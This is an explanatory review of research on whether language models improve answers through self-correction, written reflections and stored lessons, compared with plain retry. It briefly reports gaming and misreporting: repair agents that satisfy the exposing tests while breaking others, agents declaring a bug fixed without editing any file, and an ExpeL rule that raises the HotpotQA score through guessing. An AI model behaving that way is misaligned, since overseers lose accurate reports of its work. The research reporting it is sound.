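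Claude 3 Haiku repaired 43 errors but had recognised only 15, so it repaired at least 28 that it had failed to notice when asked. It presumably solved those problems again from scratch. GPT-3.5 had a much higher detection rate, 82%, but Li tested detection only on wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%.

Li writes that hints about an error's location hurt all three models, but DeepSeek-Chat repaired eight errors with a hint and five without. Either way, the result doesn't conflict with that of Tyen and colleagues, because the hints were the models' own guesses, which can be wrong about the line.

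Li also did not measure the damage rate, the share of correct answers that revision makes wrong, so we can't tell from the repair rates whether revision improves accuracy overall. If DeepSeek-Chat also spoiled five of its 470 correct answers, a damage rate of 1.1%, its five repairs would produce no net gain.

### Problems that are easier to check than to solve

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five newer models and found gains in most cases. They chose tasks partly by how easily a model can check an answer. SAT, at the easy extreme, requires the model to assign true or false to each variable in a logical formula so that every clause holds. Each extra variable doubles the number of combinations, but checking one takes a single pass through the clauses. They also used BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, and multiple-choice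 questions from HLE (Humanity's Last Exam), which require expert knowledge. The table gives the change in accuracy after one revision, in percentage points.

| Model | SAT | BBEH, open-ended | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | +30.3 | +8.6 | −1.3 | +3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +18.0 | +3.2 | −0.5 | +2.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +14.1 | +11.7 | +3.8 | +6.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | +22.2 | +5.2 | +5.8 | +7.0 |
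| Gemini Pro (3 Pro Preview; 2.5 Pro on HLE) | +3.0 | +1.4 | +1.1 | +1.2 |

On SAT, the models corrected between half and all of their errors and turned at most about 6% of their right answers wrong. This is the best case for intrinsic self-correction because the formula contains everything the model needs to check its answer. A few lines of code could check the answer more reliably, but that feedback would be external.

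The gains on the other benchmarks don't necessarily show that the models judge their own work well, because a model that starts with low accuracy can judge poorly and still improve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had started above 75% on GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, whereas the four weaker models here started between 9.5% and 42% on BBEH and HLE. At a starting accuracy of 35%, a model gains whenever the share of its wrong answers that it corrects exceeds about 0.54 times the share of its right answers that it spoils. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 20% of its wrong answers and spoiled 38% of its right ones, yet lost only half a point. On HLE it spoiled 77% of its right answers and still gained 2.5 points. It had started there at 11%, no better than guessing among nine options, so it had few right answers to lose.

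Gemini 3 Pro Preview provides better evidence. On the open-ended part of BBEH, it started at 81%, repaired about 9% of its wrong answers and damaged 0.5% of its right ones. Its repair rate was about 19 times its damage rate, well above the ratio of 4.2 needed to improve accuracy. The model could evidently identify, at least sometimes, which answers to reconsider. Accuracy rose by only 1.4 points because the model had few errors to fix and didn't repair most of them.

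Stav and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate each BBEH task for how easily a solver could check an answer. Revision tended to help more on tasks with higher ratings (rank correlation 0.65). The experiments compare a single answer with a process of two or three calls but include no majority vote, so they don't answer the objection about equal compute for these models.

### A wider panel, including reasoning models

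The largest recent study, by Zhang, is less encouraging. It covers 29 models with publicly available weights, tested on BoolQ, GSM8K and Corr2Cause, which asks whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations. One round of revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. Most changes were small. Based on the figures in Zhang's tables, the median model lost 0.6 points on BoolQ and gained 0.1 on GSM8K.

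The large changes probably have more to do with the set-up than with self-critique. Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points on GSM8K, but it started at only 17.4%, and even the much larger Qwen2.5-72B started at 40.9%. GPT-3.5 had scored 75.9% on the same problems in 2023. Scores this low suggest that the first answers had little room for step-by-step working, and Zhang reports a limit of 256 tokens for one of the models. On Corr2Cause, three different models scored exactly 84.77% before revision, most likely because they answered "no" to everything. The review prompt told models to correct any answer that the premise didn't justify, which pushes them towards "no". Qwen3-Coder-30B may therefore have risen from 56.1% to 83.7% by answering "no" more often, without finding any errors.

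Some of the losses look equally artificial. Devstral-2 fell from 91.4% to 30.5% on BoolQ, which is worse than random guessing on yes/no questions. Zhang's scoring counts answers the program can't read as wrong, which could account for much of that fall.

The panel includes eight reasoning models, which are trained to write out long working before they answer. Five learned from DeepSeek-R1's output, and three belong to Microsoft's Phi-4 family. A further review lowered accuracy on BoolQ for all eight, by 0.1 to 9.5 points, and raised accuracy on GSM8K for seven, by 0.5 to 6.5 points.

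The exception on GSM8K, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, got 1,220 of 1,319 problems right at first. Revision repaired 27 of its 99 errors and damaged 31 of its right answers. Its repair rate was nearly 11 times its damage rate, but at that level of accuracy the ratio had to be above 12 for revision to improve the score. About half of its first attempts had also run out of tokens, so in some of the repairs, the second pass may just have finished incomplete work.

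Zhang tested five wordings of the review prompt on 11 models, keeping each model's first answers to BoolQ fixed. Average accuracy fell with all five. It fell least with a neutral request to double-check, while prompts that pressed the model to switch its answer introduced more errors than they corrected.

Reasoning models sometimes reconsider unprompted, writing "wait" and changing their approach. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) looked for such shifts in more than a million reasoning traces from small Qwen and Llama models at different stages of reinforcement learning. They found shifts in about 6.3% of traces, usually alongside lower accuracy. Prompting a model to reconsider worked better when it was uncertain, which they measured by how evenly it spread its probabilities over possible next tokens. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems,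 this raised accuracy by 8.4 points from the first attempt to the second, which includes any gain a second attempt would have brought without the prompt.

These studies provide little evidence about the strongest systems. Zhang left out commercial frontier models, and the largest model d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro tested has 8 billion parameters. The best evidence for a model near the frontier is Gemini 3 Pro Preview's small gain.

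### Drafts, style and other open-ended work

Self-critique had its best early results on writing tasks with no single right answer. In *Self-Refine* (2023), Madaan, Tandon and colleagues had a model write a draft, then give itself specific feedback and rewrite the draft for up to four rounds. In conversation, evaluators preferred GPT-4's revised reply to its first in 74.6% of comparisons. The share of programs GPT-4 sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%, while its accuracy on GSM8K's grade-school math problems rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%.

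The maths score stayed flat because ChatGPT rarely changed its answers. For 94% of them, its own feedback was that everything looked good. When an outside source told the model that an answer was wrong, the gain rose to 5 points or more.

The feedback did help in the open-ended tasks. At inventing acronyms, GPT-3.5 scored 41.6% on its first attempt, 48.0% after rewriting with no feedback, 54.0% with a generic comment and 56.4% with specific criticism. When ChatGPT rewrote reviews to reverse their sentiment, it scored 0% with no feedback, 31.2% with generic comments and 43.2% with specific criticism.

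Huang and colleagues object that some of these gains come from a weak first prompt. In one task, the model had to write text containing 20 to 30 given concepts. The original prompt didn't clearly ask for all of them, but the feedback step did, and ChatGPT's coverage rose from 44.0% to 67.0%. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the concepts before any revision, and revision lowered this to 75.1%.

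This objection is strong when a user can state the requirements in advance. It is weaker for tone or conversation, where people often find it easier to recognise a fault than to say beforehand what they want. Huang and colleagues accept that models may be able to judge whether a reply is inappropriate, even though they struggle to find errors in reasoning. An agent's task is usually more like maths than conversation, and an agent that misjudges its own trials may also store lessons based on those misjudgements.

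### Models trained to correct themselves

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, changed the model's weights instead of its prompt. Before this training, prompting Gemini 1.5 Flash to review its answers to competition maths problems lowered its accuracy from 52.6% to 41.4%. The model corrected wrong answers to 4.6% of the problems but replaced correct answers with wrong ones on 15.8%.

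The first approach was to train the model to imitate examples of successful corrections. After one version of this training, accuracy still fell from 55.4% to 41.2% when the model reviewed its answers. Another version paired wrong answers with right ones and added examples of right answers left unchanged. After that training, the model's revisions never changed whether an answer was correct, so accuracy was 55.0% both before and after review.

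Kumar and colleagues identify two problems with imitation. The examples contain mistakes the model made before training, and skill at fixing those doesn't carry over to the different mistakes it makes afterward. The model can also learn the easy strategy of giving the best first answer it can and then barely changing it.

SCoRe uses reinforcement learning to train a model on the mistakes it currently makes. The first stage improves the second answer while keeping the first close to what the original model would have written, so that the model still has errors to practise correcting. The second stage rewards both answers, with a bonus when the second improves on the first.

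The trained model gained 4.4 points by reviewing its answers, whereas the original model lost 11.2. The paper's headline figure of 15.6 points is the difference between the two. Nearly all of that difference came from spoiling fewer right answers. Revision spoiled a right answer on 1.4% of problems, down from 15.8%, and repaired a wrong one on 5.8%, up only slightly from 4.6%. Zhang notes that a later method, S²R, also uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to verify and correct its answers.

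SCoRe is good evidence that a model can learn to correct itself without external feedback at inference time, but it doesn't show that a fixed model will do so with the right prompt. SCoRe needs outcome labels during training, which come from a checker that compares each answer with the reference. The model learns from these labels when to leave an answer alone. Prompting can only draw on the judgement the model already has, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's was poor enough that reviewing its answers lowered its score by 11 points. Reflexion and ExpeL keep the weights fixed, so SCoRe's results don't transfer to them unless the model they use has already had this kind of training.

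## Whether a lesson beats simply trying again

A lesson is worth writing only if it raises an agent's success rate above that of plain retry.

### The baseline that a lesson has to beat

An agent that solves each task with probability p = 0.3 will solve 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ ≈ 88% of them within k = 6 independent trials. But p differs between tasks, and an average score doesn't show the differences. An agent that solves half of the tasks with probability 0.6 and can never solve the other half also scores 30% on the first trial, but it solves only about 50% of the tasks within six trials (0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁶) ≈ 0.50).

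Researchers therefore have to run the retries and count the successes. In VRL-Bench, Bai and colleagues' test harness, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 39 of 100 WebShop requests on its first trial and 45 within six trials. If all the requests had been equally hard, it would have solved about 95 within six trials (1 − 0.61⁶).

The tasks that remain after a failed trial are also harder on average. In the example with two kinds of task, 70% are unsolved after the first trial, and only two in seven of those are solvable. The second trial therefore succeeds on 17% of them, compared with 30% on the first. A fair test starts both agents from the same failed first trial and gives them the same number of further trials.

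Plain retry needs some randomness to work. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, found that a code model wrote the same program on every retry when it always chose its most probable token, a setting that would have made plain retry look worthless.

### Six trials with and without lessons

Bai and colleagues compared plain retry with Reflexion and two later methods: Dynamic Cheatsheet, which keeps rewriting a single sheet of notes, and ACE, which adds entries to a playbook. In these tests, both later methods started each case with an empty memory and learned only from failures on that case. All the agents shared the same first trial on each case and stopped at the first success or after six trials.

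The tests used 640 MiniWoB web exercises (ten instances of each of 64 types) and 100 WebShop requests. The table gives success within six trials.

| Model and environment | Plain retry | Reflexion | Dynamic Cheatsheet | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MiniWoB | 87.3% | 88.9% | 85.8% | 89.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, MiniWoB | 82.5% | 85.9% | 81.6% | 84.5% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX, MiniWoB | 82.5% | 81.2% | 79.2% | 82.7% |
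| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, WebShop | 45% | 51% | 46% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, WebShop | 39% | 55% | 45% | 50% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX, WebShop | 50% | 46% | 39% | 45% |

Reflexion beat plain retry in four of the six settings, ACE in five and Dynamic Cheatsheet in two, but most of the differences are small. Six of the 18 comparisons with plain retry have 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero, where chance alone would produce about one. Four of the six are gains (one for Reflexion, three for ACE) and two are losses, both for Dynamic Cheatsheet with GLM-4.7-FlashX. The intervals don't include the variation from rerunning the models.

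Reflexion's effect depended heavily on the model. It helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4 nano in both environments and lowered GLM-4.7-FlashX's score in both. Its one clear gain was with GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop, where Shinn and colleagues had found almost no benefit in 2023. GPT-5.4 nano failed 72 requests on its first trial. It completed 11 of these in five plain retries and 27 in five trials with reflections.

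Some of the WebShop gain may have come from more thorough shopping. DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged about eight actions per trial with reflections and about five with plain retry, based on dividing the reported actions by the number of trials. Both agents had the same limit of 15.

### Hiding the lessons some of the time

An agent can exploit a lesson by acting on what earlier failures seem to show, or explore by trying something else. To study this trade-off, Bai and colleagues used the ALFWorld and HotpotQA benchmarks from the original Reflexion paper, with GPT-4o-mini as the actor. In the intermediate conditions, the agent wrote a reflection after every failure, but the program hid all the reflections with a fixed probability before each new trial.

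| Chance of hiding the reflections | HotpotQA, five trials | ALFWorld, six trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (always shown) | 49% | 76.1% |
| 25% | 45% | 81.3% |
| 50% | 49% | 77.6% |
| 75% | 46% | 76.1% |
| 100% (never shown) | 50% | 74.6% |

On HotpotQA, the score of the agent without reflections rose from 36% to 50% as it correctly answered 14 questions it had first got wrong. The corresponding agent in the early Reflexion experiment corrected none. Bai and colleagues estimate that only about 20% of GPT-4o-mini's later attempts without reflections were exact repeats, so much of the large advantage reported for reflections in 2023 probably came from comparing them with a baseline whose attempts hardly varied.

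The gap between reflection and plain retry on ALFWorld also shrank, from 22 points after up to 12 trials in 2023 to 1.5 points after six trials with GPT-4o-mini. Reflections helped the agent succeed sooner, as it had solved 76.1% of the tasks after three trials with them and 67.2% without. In the last three trials, the agent with reflections solved no more tasks, and the agent without them nearly caught up.

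Hiding the reflections a quarter of the time gave the highest final score on ALFWorld, but its 6.7-point lead over plain retry could be due to chance (95% interval −2.2 to +15.7). Averaged over all six trials, its success rate was 7.1 points higher than plain retry's (interval +0.9 to +13.3), the only one of the six comparisons reported for this experiment whose interval excludes zero.

The schedules also recovered different tasks. On ALFWorld, always showing reflections solved 15 tasks that plain retry did not, and plain retry solved 13 that it did not. Of the 58 tasks that failed on the first trial, the best single schedule recovered 33 and all five together recovered 49. Bai and colleagues take this as evidence that different ways of continuing suit different failures. But they ran each schedule only once, and five runs of plain retry would also have recovered somewhat different tasks,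 so random variation could explain part of the result.

Reflections did make the agent less repetitive. On ALFWorld, it exactly repeated an earlier failed sequence of actions in an estimated 10.9% of later trials with reflections, compared with 37.6% without them. None of the 304 exact repeats succeeded, as expected in an environment that resets to the same state. Only 19.5% of the trials with a new sequence succeeded.

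Bai and colleagues designed a scheduler, VEX², in which a language model decides how to use the remaining trials. After each failure, the model reads the records of all failed trials and the number of trials left. It then lists competing plans, assigns a number of trials to each, and writes guidance for the next trial. The agent reads the full response but doesn't have to follow the allocation, and the model makes a new allocation after the next failure.

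In a WebShop case that Bai and colleagues chose as an illustration, the agent had to buy foundation in shade MN4. It found the shade but bought the wrong product. The Reflexion agent then tried a different product but didn't select MN4, and returned to the original product for its last four trials. VEX² kept the shade and allocated three of its five remaining trials to a different product, two to rechecking the first one and none to buying it again unchanged. It succeeded on the next trial.

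VEX² beat plain retry in all six settings, by 1.6 to 6.6 points on MiniWoB and 8 to 17 on WebShop. Four of the intervals exclude zero. With GPT-5.4 nano, it led Reflexion by only about one point in each environment. The evidence comes from the scheduler's designers, who tested the complete method, so it doesn't show whether the gains come from dividing up the trials.

### Retrying 181 failed repairs of Python bugs

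A failed software repair leaves edited files and test output, which give the model more to learn from than a rejected purchase does. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 75 real bugs from Python projects to an agent built on gpt-5.4-mini. The agent saw the public description of the bug and the output of the failing tests, and could produce at most eight responses. It attempted each bug six times and failed 181 times in total. Ye and colleagues then retried each failure from the original files in five ways.

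| Text added to the retry | Repaired | Difference from plain retry (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain retry) | 29.8% | |
| Shortened transcript of the failed attempt | 39.2% | +9.4 points (−0.5 to +18.9) |
| Lesson written by the model | 37.2% | +7.2 points (−2.3 to +17.4) |
| Digest of the test results, extracted by a program | 35.4% | +5.5 points (−1.2 to +12.8) |
| Lesson and digest | 39.8% | +9.9 points (+1.5 to +19.1) |

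Every kind of memory had a higher success rate than plain retry, but none of the gains was statistically significant after correcting for four comparisons. The 181 failures came from only 52 bugs, and some bugs were harder than others. Of the failures, 63 were not repaired in any condition and 17 were repaired in all five. Ye and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a 7-point gain would take about 106 to 210 bugs with failures.

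Partial results from the interrupted experiment show how small samples can mislead. When 46 bugs were complete, the transcript appeared to add 18.6 points, a significant result (p = 0.007 after correction). On the remaining 29 bugs, the transcript did 5.9 points worse than plain retry.

The lesson did no better than the transcript the model wrote it from. It scored 1.7 points lower with gpt-5.4-mini and 3.5 points lower in a repeat with the larger gpt-5.4, although both intervals include a modest advantage for the lesson. Summarizing the failure took an extra model call and produced no detectable gain in repairs.

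The memory conditions also told the agent that its previous attempt had failed, which could itself have changed its behaviour. To check, Ye and colleagues ran new retries with this notice alone. For gpt-5.4-mini, on 156 of the failures, the success rates were 28% for plain retry, 31% with the notice, 37% with the lesson and 43% with the transcript. For gpt-5.4, the rates in the same order were 48%, 41%, 47% and 58%. Of 12 planned comparisons, only the transcript's 12-point advantage over the notice with gpt-5.4-mini was significant. So the notice probably doesn't explain all of the transcript's effect, but it remains uncertain whether the lesson helps more than the notice alone.

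Memory seems to have helped mainly by getting the agent to edit something. In the main experiment, 30.9% of plain retries ended without changing any source file, compared with 13.8% of retries with the transcript. The plain-retry agent declared the job finished without having changed anything 22 times, while the agent with the transcript did so four times. Among retries that edited a file changed in the official fix, success rates were much closer, at 44% for plain retry and 46% to 53% with memory. Many attempts ran out of responses, so allowing more responses might reduce this benefit.

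In 92.8% of failures, the lesson named a file that the official fix changed. But when the failed attempt had edited something, the lesson named a correct file 96% of the time, and the attempt had already edited one 95% of the time. The lessons also listed more files, an average of 2.3 compared with 1.0 edited in the attempts. Nearly all the lessons' extra correct locations came from attempts in which the agent had edited nothing. Retries succeeded only slightly more often when the lesson listed a correct file first (37.6%) than when it did not (34.8%).

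The scores above count a repair as successful if it passes the tests that exposed the bug. After seeing the main results, Ye and colleagues ran each project's full test suite on the successful repairs. Three of 54 repairs from plain retry failed other tests that the official fix passes, as did three of 67 with lessons, 11 of 71 with transcripts and 16 of 72 with the lesson and digest together. When repairs with such failures are excluded, the lesson leads plain retry by 7.2 points and the transcript leads it by 5.0. Ye and colleagues hypothesize that seeing the detailed test output encourages the agent to satisfy those particular tests at the expense of the rest of the program.

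### Showing a model its own failed attempt

Verma's experiments with small code models give stronger evidence against learning from a failure. Verma tested three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on 378 short Python exercises, with up to eight retries. In the placebo condition, the model saw its failed program and was told only that it was incorrect. The feedback condition added the failing input, the expected output and the actual output. The reflection condition also told the model to diagnose the failure in words before rewriting the program.

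| Model size | First attempt | Plain retry | Placebo | Feedback | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion | 70.9% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

The smallest model scored 12 points higher with feedback than on its first attempt, and 18 points higher with plain retry. The test results themselves gave no detectable benefit over the placebo at any model size, and at 7 billion weights no condition differed significantly from plain retry.

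Verma's explanation is anchoring, where a model that sees its old program tends to make small edits to it when it needs a different approach. After the model had seen its failed attempt, 33% to 68% of retries were near-identical programs, compared with 2% to 14% with plain retry. Reflection weakened this tendency but didn't remove it.

The harm seems to come specifically from the model's own failed attempt, rather than from the distraction of a longer prompt. When Verma added the model's successful solutions to other exercises, accuracy did not change significantly. The harm was greatest for weak models. Across six configurations from two model families, seeing the failed program lowered accuracy by 1.9 to 13.8 points. The largest drop was for a model that started at 20.1%, and the smallest was for one that started at 70.9%. A stronger model's failed program is more likely to be close to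 correct, so copying most of it does less damage.

Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, found a similar penalty in formal theorem proving. The models wrote proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. For each problem, Li and Li used the same failed proof throughout and varied what the model saw before trying again. The table shows how many problems each model solved in at least one of four independent attempts.

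| Added to an instruction to write a correct proof | Qwen3.6-27B, of 167 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45 | 34 |
| Notice of an earlier failure | 33 | 35 |
| Notice and failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Notice and error message | 41 | 30 |
| Notice, failed proof and error message | 40 | 12 |
| Notice and failed proof of another theorem | 42 | 33 |

The models did much worse when they saw their own failed proof, but not when they saw a failed proof of something else. When Li and Li replaced the model's own proof with the other one, exact copying of the earlier proof fell from 16.6% to 0.6% for Qwen and from 60.8% to 1.6% for DeepSeek-Prover. This fits Verma's account, although it doesn't prove that copying caused the lower scores.

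For Qwen, adding the correct error message to the failed proof raised the number of solved problems from 18 to 40. An error message from a similar failure on another problem raised it only to 27, so the message's specific content mattered. Still, 40 was no better than the 45 that Qwen solved from the instruction alone. The message had only offset the harm caused by showing the failed proof. Most of this recovery came from proofs in an obsolete version of Lean, where the message could direct the model away from old syntax, so the effect may be smaller for other errors.

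Li and Li also ran longer sequences on 11 problems for each model. After 64 attempts, Qwen had solved 44.5% of its sequences when given its earlier proofs and their errors, and 62.8% with plain retry, though with so few problems the difference could be chance. For DeepSeek-Prover, the figures were 24.5% and 75.3%, a difference far too large to be chance.

Most of this evidence concerns raw attempts, but a written lesson can leave the attempt out. Bai and colleagues' reflections reduced exact repetition, while Verma found the opposite with failed programs. But even a lesson that copies no text from the attempt can anchor an agent to a mistaken account of the failure, as in the foundation case.

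### Feedback that names the defect

The best result for reflection comes from tasks where an outside judge explains what is wrong. In *DecompGym* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026), coding agents write programs that solve optimization problems by a prescribed method. A program has to run, return a valid, near-optimal answer and use the prescribed method. A language model reads the code to check whether it uses the method, and explains its verdict.

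Cheng and colleagues tested 12 models on 81 problems, and 119 of the 972 first attempts failed. Under plain retry, the agent started again from the original task. Under reflection, the same model read the failed program, its output and the judge's explanation, then wrote advice. The agent then tried again with both the advice and the failed program.

Overall, 66% of retries with reflection succeeded, compared with 39% of plain retries. These percentages exaggerate the difference somewhat, because a single problem can contribute as many as nine failed retries. On the first retry, which gives a cleaner comparison, 94 of the 119 failed problems (79%) were solved with reflection and 67 (56%) without. After ten attempts, the totals were 117 and 110, so the advantage had mostly disappeared.

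Reflection was especially effective when the judge had objected to the method. The next attempt met every requirement in 41 of 44 of these cases. When the answer simply wasn't good enough, the only feedback was that it had to improve, and 25 of 64 attempts succeeded.

One example involved cutting stock, the problem of meeting orders from as few pieces of material as possible. Claude Sonnet 5 found a solution with 87 pieces and correctly labelled it optimal. But its program had compared only the cutting patterns it had generated, so it hadn't proved that nothing better existed. Under plain retry, the model made the same unsupported claim in all ten attempts. After reading the judge's explanation, it added the missing check and passed on the next attempt. If a model makes the same error almost every time, p is close to zero, and a single sentence about the error can help much more than further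 retries.

The result depends heavily on this one model, which made 92 of the 96 unproven claims of optimality. If those claims had counted as passes, reflection's lead after two attempts would have fallen from 27 problems to eight. GPT-6 Luna, which failed mostly because its answers weren't good enough, solved 75 problems within three attempts with reflection and 76 with plain retry. The experiment also can't separate the effects of the old program, the judge's explanation and the model's advice.

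Useful advice can come from sources other than the failure itself. In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, Aphale and Singh (2026) had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B write programs for a simulated robot arm that lifts and stacks cubes. They collected 252 failures and allowed up to five retries from the original scene. A fixed table matched each type of failure to short instructions, such as to grasp an object before lifting it.

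These instructions raised the recovery rate to 85.3%, from 68.3% for plain retry. But the rate was 86.1% both with instructions chosen for a different type of failure and with one fixed set of instructions for each task. The model seems to have benefited from general advice about the task, which it could have received before failing. When Aphale and Singh supplied such advice from the start, along with a reworded instruction, success on the first attempt rose from 19.3% to 36.9%.

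In an earlier evaluation with a slightly different prompt, retries with the model's own critiques recovered 56.0% of the failures, fewer than plain retry. The model didn't see its previous program in those retries, so copying from it can't explain the result. The model may have written poor advice, but the experiment doesn't establish why the critiques failed.

Even fixed advice can be wrong for a task. When the arm had to fit a nut by holding its rim, the instructions were to grasp objects at the centre, and recovery fell from 97.5% with plain retry to 82.5%. Advice may also help a stronger model less. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B recovered the same 52 of 55 stacking failures with or without the instructions.

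### The cost of the extra text

Giving each method the same number of trials favours lessons if they make each trial more expensive. *Are Retrials All You Need?* (Potamitis and Arora, 2025) therefore compares methods on the same dollar budget, using GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B on HumanEval, HotpotQA and Game of 24, a puzzle where players combine four numbers to make 24. Simple step-by-step prompting with plain retries did better for its cost than Reflexion or tree of thoughts, a method that searches through alternative lines of reasoning. But on HumanEval, plain retries levelled off early, and Potamitis and Arora expect both other methods to overtake them with a larger budget.

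The extra cost varies widely. In the Python bug study, a plain retry cost about 2.1 cents, the transcript added 0.4 cents and the lesson added 0.9. Divided by the success rates, the cost per repaired failure was about 7 cents for plain retry, 6.4 for the transcript and 8.1 for the lesson. These differences are small, and the success rates are uncertain enough that the order could easily be reversed.

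In Li and Li's long sequences, however, the prompt carried earlier proofs and errors forward. With Qwen, an average attempt used about 9,100 input tokens, compared with 115 for a plain retry. With a budget of 200,000 tokens for each sequence, repair finished 25.9 points behind plain retry for Qwen and 73.5 points behind for DeepSeek-Prover. Repair compared better when only the tokens that the model wrote were counted, but it still had no advantage over plain retry.

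Reflection can also use more tokens but take less time. For Claude Sonnet 5 in DecompGym, it raised average token use per problem from 105,100 to 133,300 but cut the agent's working time from 121 seconds to 108, because the agent needed fewer attempts.

On WebShop, Reflexion used two to four times as many tokens as plain retry, depending on the model. More plain retries wouldn't necessarily have been a better use of those tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Flash recovered only six of its 61 initial failures in five plain retries, so most of the remaining requests were probably very unlikely to succeed on any further attempt. Reflexion recovered 12 and ACE 20, though ACE used four times as many tokens as plain retry.

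## How lessons are collected across many tasks

A lesson can be worth writing even if it helps no more than a retry on the task that produced it, because the agent writes it once and can then read it before many other tasks. Researchers usually test such lessons by giving the agent one attempt at each new task and comparing its results with those of the same agent without a memory.

Zhao and colleagues tested ExpeL in this way in the summer of 2023.

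### Practice trials

The ExpeL agent first attempts a set of training tasks using Reflexion's loop, with up to three retries per task. It stores every trajectory, successful or failed, in an experience pool. GPT-3.5 generates the actions and reflections.

The retries turn some failures into successes, which the agent can later use as examples. They also produce pairs of trials in which the agent failed and then solved the same task. Because Zhao and colleagues used only deterministic environments, the different outcomes must come from the agent's actions. A model that compares the two trials therefore has more information than one that reflects on a single failure. It still has to guess which differences mattered, since the trials may diverge at many steps.

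GPT-4 then reads these pairs one at a time and turns them into rules. Next, it reads groups of successful trials from different tasks (eight at a time for HotpotQA and ALFWorld, four for WebShop) and looks for patterns they share. Its prompt includes instructions to keep the rules general and not mention particular trials.

### Editing the list of rules

After each comparison, GPT-4 edits the existing list of rules using four operations. Each rule has a count that the operations change.

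| Operation | When the prompt recommends it | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|
| ADD | The rule differs from the existing ones and applies to other tasks | Starts at 2 |
| UPVOTE | An existing rule is strongly relevant | Rises by 1 |
| EDIT | An existing rule is too narrow or could be better | Rises by 1 |
| DOWNVOTE | A rule contradicts or duplicates another | Falls by 1; the program deletes the rule at 0 |

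GPT-4 can make at most four changes after each comparison, and no more than one to any existing rule.

One of the ALFWorld rules is to consider how people normally use an item when searching for it. A pan, for example, is more likely to be on a stove burner or countertop than in a cabinet or drawer. In an invented history of such a rule, GPT-4 adds it after comparing a failed and a successful search for a pan, and its count starts at two. GPT-4 upvotes the rule when a pair of trials involving a mug supports it, then edits it to include the pan example. Each change adds one, bringing the count to four. Later, GPT-4 reads a group of successes in which the pan was in a cabinet and downvotes the rule, lowering its count to three, so it would take three more downvotes to delete it.

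If the first two comparisons after the rule was added had both gone against it, its count would have fallen from two to zero, and the rule would have been removed before the later comparisons could support it. The order of the comparisons can therefore determine which rules are kept.

Zhao and colleagues introduced the counts because even a successful trial can contain poor decisions and lead to a bad rule. But a count only shows how often GPT-4 agreed with a rule while reading old trials. The procedure never tests whether the agent does better with the rule in its prompt, and a rule that gets no votes keeps its count of two indefinitely.

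The published lists also contain faults that downvotes should have removed. Two of the 13 HotpotQA rules give nearly the same advice about keeping separate notes on each thing being compared. One WebShop rule is to avoid overly specific searches, while another is to include every requirement in the search.

### One attempt at a new task

When a new task arrives, the prompt includes the whole list of rules and a few successful trajectories from similar training tasks. An embedding model converts each task description into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program picks the trajectories whose task vectors have the largest inner product with the new task's vector, up to six for HotpotQA and two for the other environments. The agent then makes a single attempt.

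Zhao and colleagues used the 100 HotpotQA questions, 134 ALFWorld tasks and 100 WebShop requests from the earlier ReAct and Reflexion experiments. They gathered experience on one half of each set and tested on the other, then swapped the halves. GPT-3.5 chose the agent's actions in all the tests.

| Agent | HotpotQA, success | ALFWorld, success | WebShop, mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, no memory | 28% | 40% | 0.665 |
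| Rules only | 36% | 50% | 0.675 |
| Retrieved trajectories only | 31% | 55% | 0.670 |
| Rules and trajectories | 39% | 59% | 0.701 |

The full system answered 11 more questions than ReAct on HotpotQA and solved about 25 more household tasks. It gained much less on WebShop, where Reflexion had also struggled.

Rules helped more on HotpotQA, and retrieved trajectories helped more on ALFWorld, possibly because a trajectory shows the order in which to act. ReAct solved none of the ALFWorld tasks that involve examining an object under a lamp, and rules alone didn't help. Retrieved trajectories raised the success rate on these tasks to 17%, and combining them with rules raised it to 39%. In one ReAct trial, the agent found a mug on a shelf but left it there. It switched on a lamp, tried to examine, open and lift the mug, and finally went looking for a magnifying glass. It only had to pick up the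 mug before using the lamp. A successful trajectory includes those steps in order, whereas the closest rule in the published list is only to interact physically with an object that has to be examined.

One influential rule for HotpotQA was to look back over what the agent had already read if further searches found nothing. For example, one question asked which team a basketball player nicknamed "Scat" had led to victory in 1939. The ReAct agent answered that no information was available. The ExpeL agent had read about only one likely player, so it assumed he was the right one and named his team, the Oklahoma Sooners. The answer was correct, but it was a guess. HotpotQA scores a wrong answer the same as a blank one, so a rule that encourages guessing can raise the score without making the agent better at finding information.

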